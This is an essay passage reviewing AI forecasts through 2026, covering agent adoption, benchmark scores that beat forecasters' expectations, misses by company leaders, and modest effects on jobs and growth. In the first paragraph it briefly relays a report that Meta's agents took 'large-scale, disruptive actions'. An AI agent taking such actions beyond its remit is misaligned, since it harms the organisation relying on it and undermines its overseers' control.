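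Agents became more useful in 2026. Dominski and colleagues date the wide use of agents at work to January. Benaich writes in *The State of AI Report 2026* (2026) that agents are doing valuable work in software and science. He cites an OpenAI study in which use of its coding agent grew fastest among people who aren't developers, such as lawyers and recruiters. Benaich invests in AI companies and OpenAI sells the product, so both have reasons to emphasise growth. But AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays an August report that Meta had dropped a plan to reorganise itself around AI, which included cutting some teams by 60%. Its agents had taken "large-scale, disruptive actions".

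Altman's prediction was about a year early for programming and possibly for some office work. Even in late 2026, it had not come true for the workforce as a whole.

### Whether nearly everyone was too slow

Todd concludes from the record of the previous 18 months that almost everyone underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public did worst, and AI experts did somewhat better. Those who were too optimistic were mostly company leaders, and they were only slightly so. He suggests that readers could have done well by expecting what the leaders predicted for six months ahead to arrive in six to 18 months.

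His own mistakes help explain the pattern. Early in 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, the old trend was about eight points a year and the new one about 15, so someone undecided between them would expect 11.5. That forecast would be too low if the fast trend continued and too high if it ended. If many sensible people hedged this way, they would all be wrong in the same direction, whichever happened.

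He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow when they are low. Low scores tend to multiply rather than increase by a fixed amount, so a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Four doublings take a score from 2% to 32%, whereas four increases of two percentage points take it only to 10%.

The choice of questions makes Todd's conclusion look stronger than it is. Forecasters usually pick tests that current models fail, so scores have a lot of room to rise. Other questions can give the opposite impression. Marcus counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct, but at least one that he carried over to 2026, that AGI would not arrive, was a safe prediction for a single year. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, written the year after ChatGPT's launch, looked at 32 milestones from the 2016 AI Impacts survey and judged the researchers "just right"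 overall. AI could write school essays earlier than many expected but still couldn't fold laundry.

Training for particular benchmarks could also have inflated the scores. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. But Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that, on the hardest set, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the 28 problems OpenAI could see and 50% of the 20 it couldn't, which is some evidence against simple memorisation. This doesn't rule out training on similar problems. Naam's comparison with work inside OpenAI and Google also suggests that benchmark scores still overstate practical ability.

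The outcomes are related, too. One improvement in reasoning can raise scores in mathematics, programming and cybersecurity together, so ten underestimates are not ten independent pieces of evidence. If the errors on $n$ questions have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, they tell us about as much about the average error as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent questions would. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.5, that is only 1.8.

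Earlier forecasts were also too low, which weakens the objection that eighteen months is a short period and happened to be a fast one. In Steinhardt's data, the Metaculus tournament and the institute's 2022 tournament, people underestimated benchmark scores over periods that began between 2019 and 2022. It is therefore reasonable to expect forecasts of benchmark scores to be too low, particularly when generalists make them or they look several years ahead, though the single-year survey and *AI 2027* were exceptions.

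Company leaders have a worse record on a different set of predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent claims, had settled five of its 11 forecasts by September 2026. It counted only the Olympiad gold medal forecast as a hit. The misses included Altman's prediction about agents, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Five claims chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, but they show where Todd's adjustment works. In January 2026, the head of Claude Code said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code, so Amodei was only slightly early about his own company. Musk's claim had not come true by late 2026.

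People who forecast the short term well may not be the best at forecasting the long term. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on catastrophic risks by 2100. Questions due in 2030 will test somewhat longer-term forecasts. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

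### Forecasts about jobs and growth

In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania accepts that people who predicted rapid AI progress were right, but asks where the growth and job losses are. Recent forecasts about the economy fit this picture, although some measures of use and revenue have also exceeded expectations:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
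| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Sales through shopping agents | State of AI Report, 2025: over 5% of a major retailer's online sales within a year | No known case |
| GDP and total employment | Most forecasters: no large effect by late 2026 | No large effect |

Todd's own revenue forecast could still prove too high. His median for leading AI companies was $225 billion by the end of 2026.

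The last row is mainly evidence against forecasts of a large effect very soon. Geoffrey Hinton, for instance, predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. By 2026, AI had changed radiologists' work but had not replaced them.

Totals can also hide effects on young workers, as in Dominski and colleagues' study. The Decoder reports that employment among American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024, while the number of older developers has kept growing. Studies cited in the same report found productivity gains of 14% to 26% in customer support and software development, and weaker or negative effects on tasks that need more judgement. The fall in employment among young developers has not so far been followed by mass unemployment.

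Longer-term economic forecasts remain modest even when they assume rapid technical progress. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a 2026 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, who surveyed economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. In a scenario of moderate AI progress to 2030, respondents expected AI to add 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual economic growth. With rapid progress, only the AI specialists expected growth of more than 4% a year.

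Forecasters underestimated AI benchmark scores, but that doesn't show that these forecasts are too low. How quickly models learn mathematics is a different question from how quickly hospitals and banks reorganise their work, and the same forecasters overestimated progress in hydrogen and carbon capture, which depend on building new plants. If AI progress turns out to be rapid, the forecasts for that scenario will be a much better test than the absence of a large effect by 2026.
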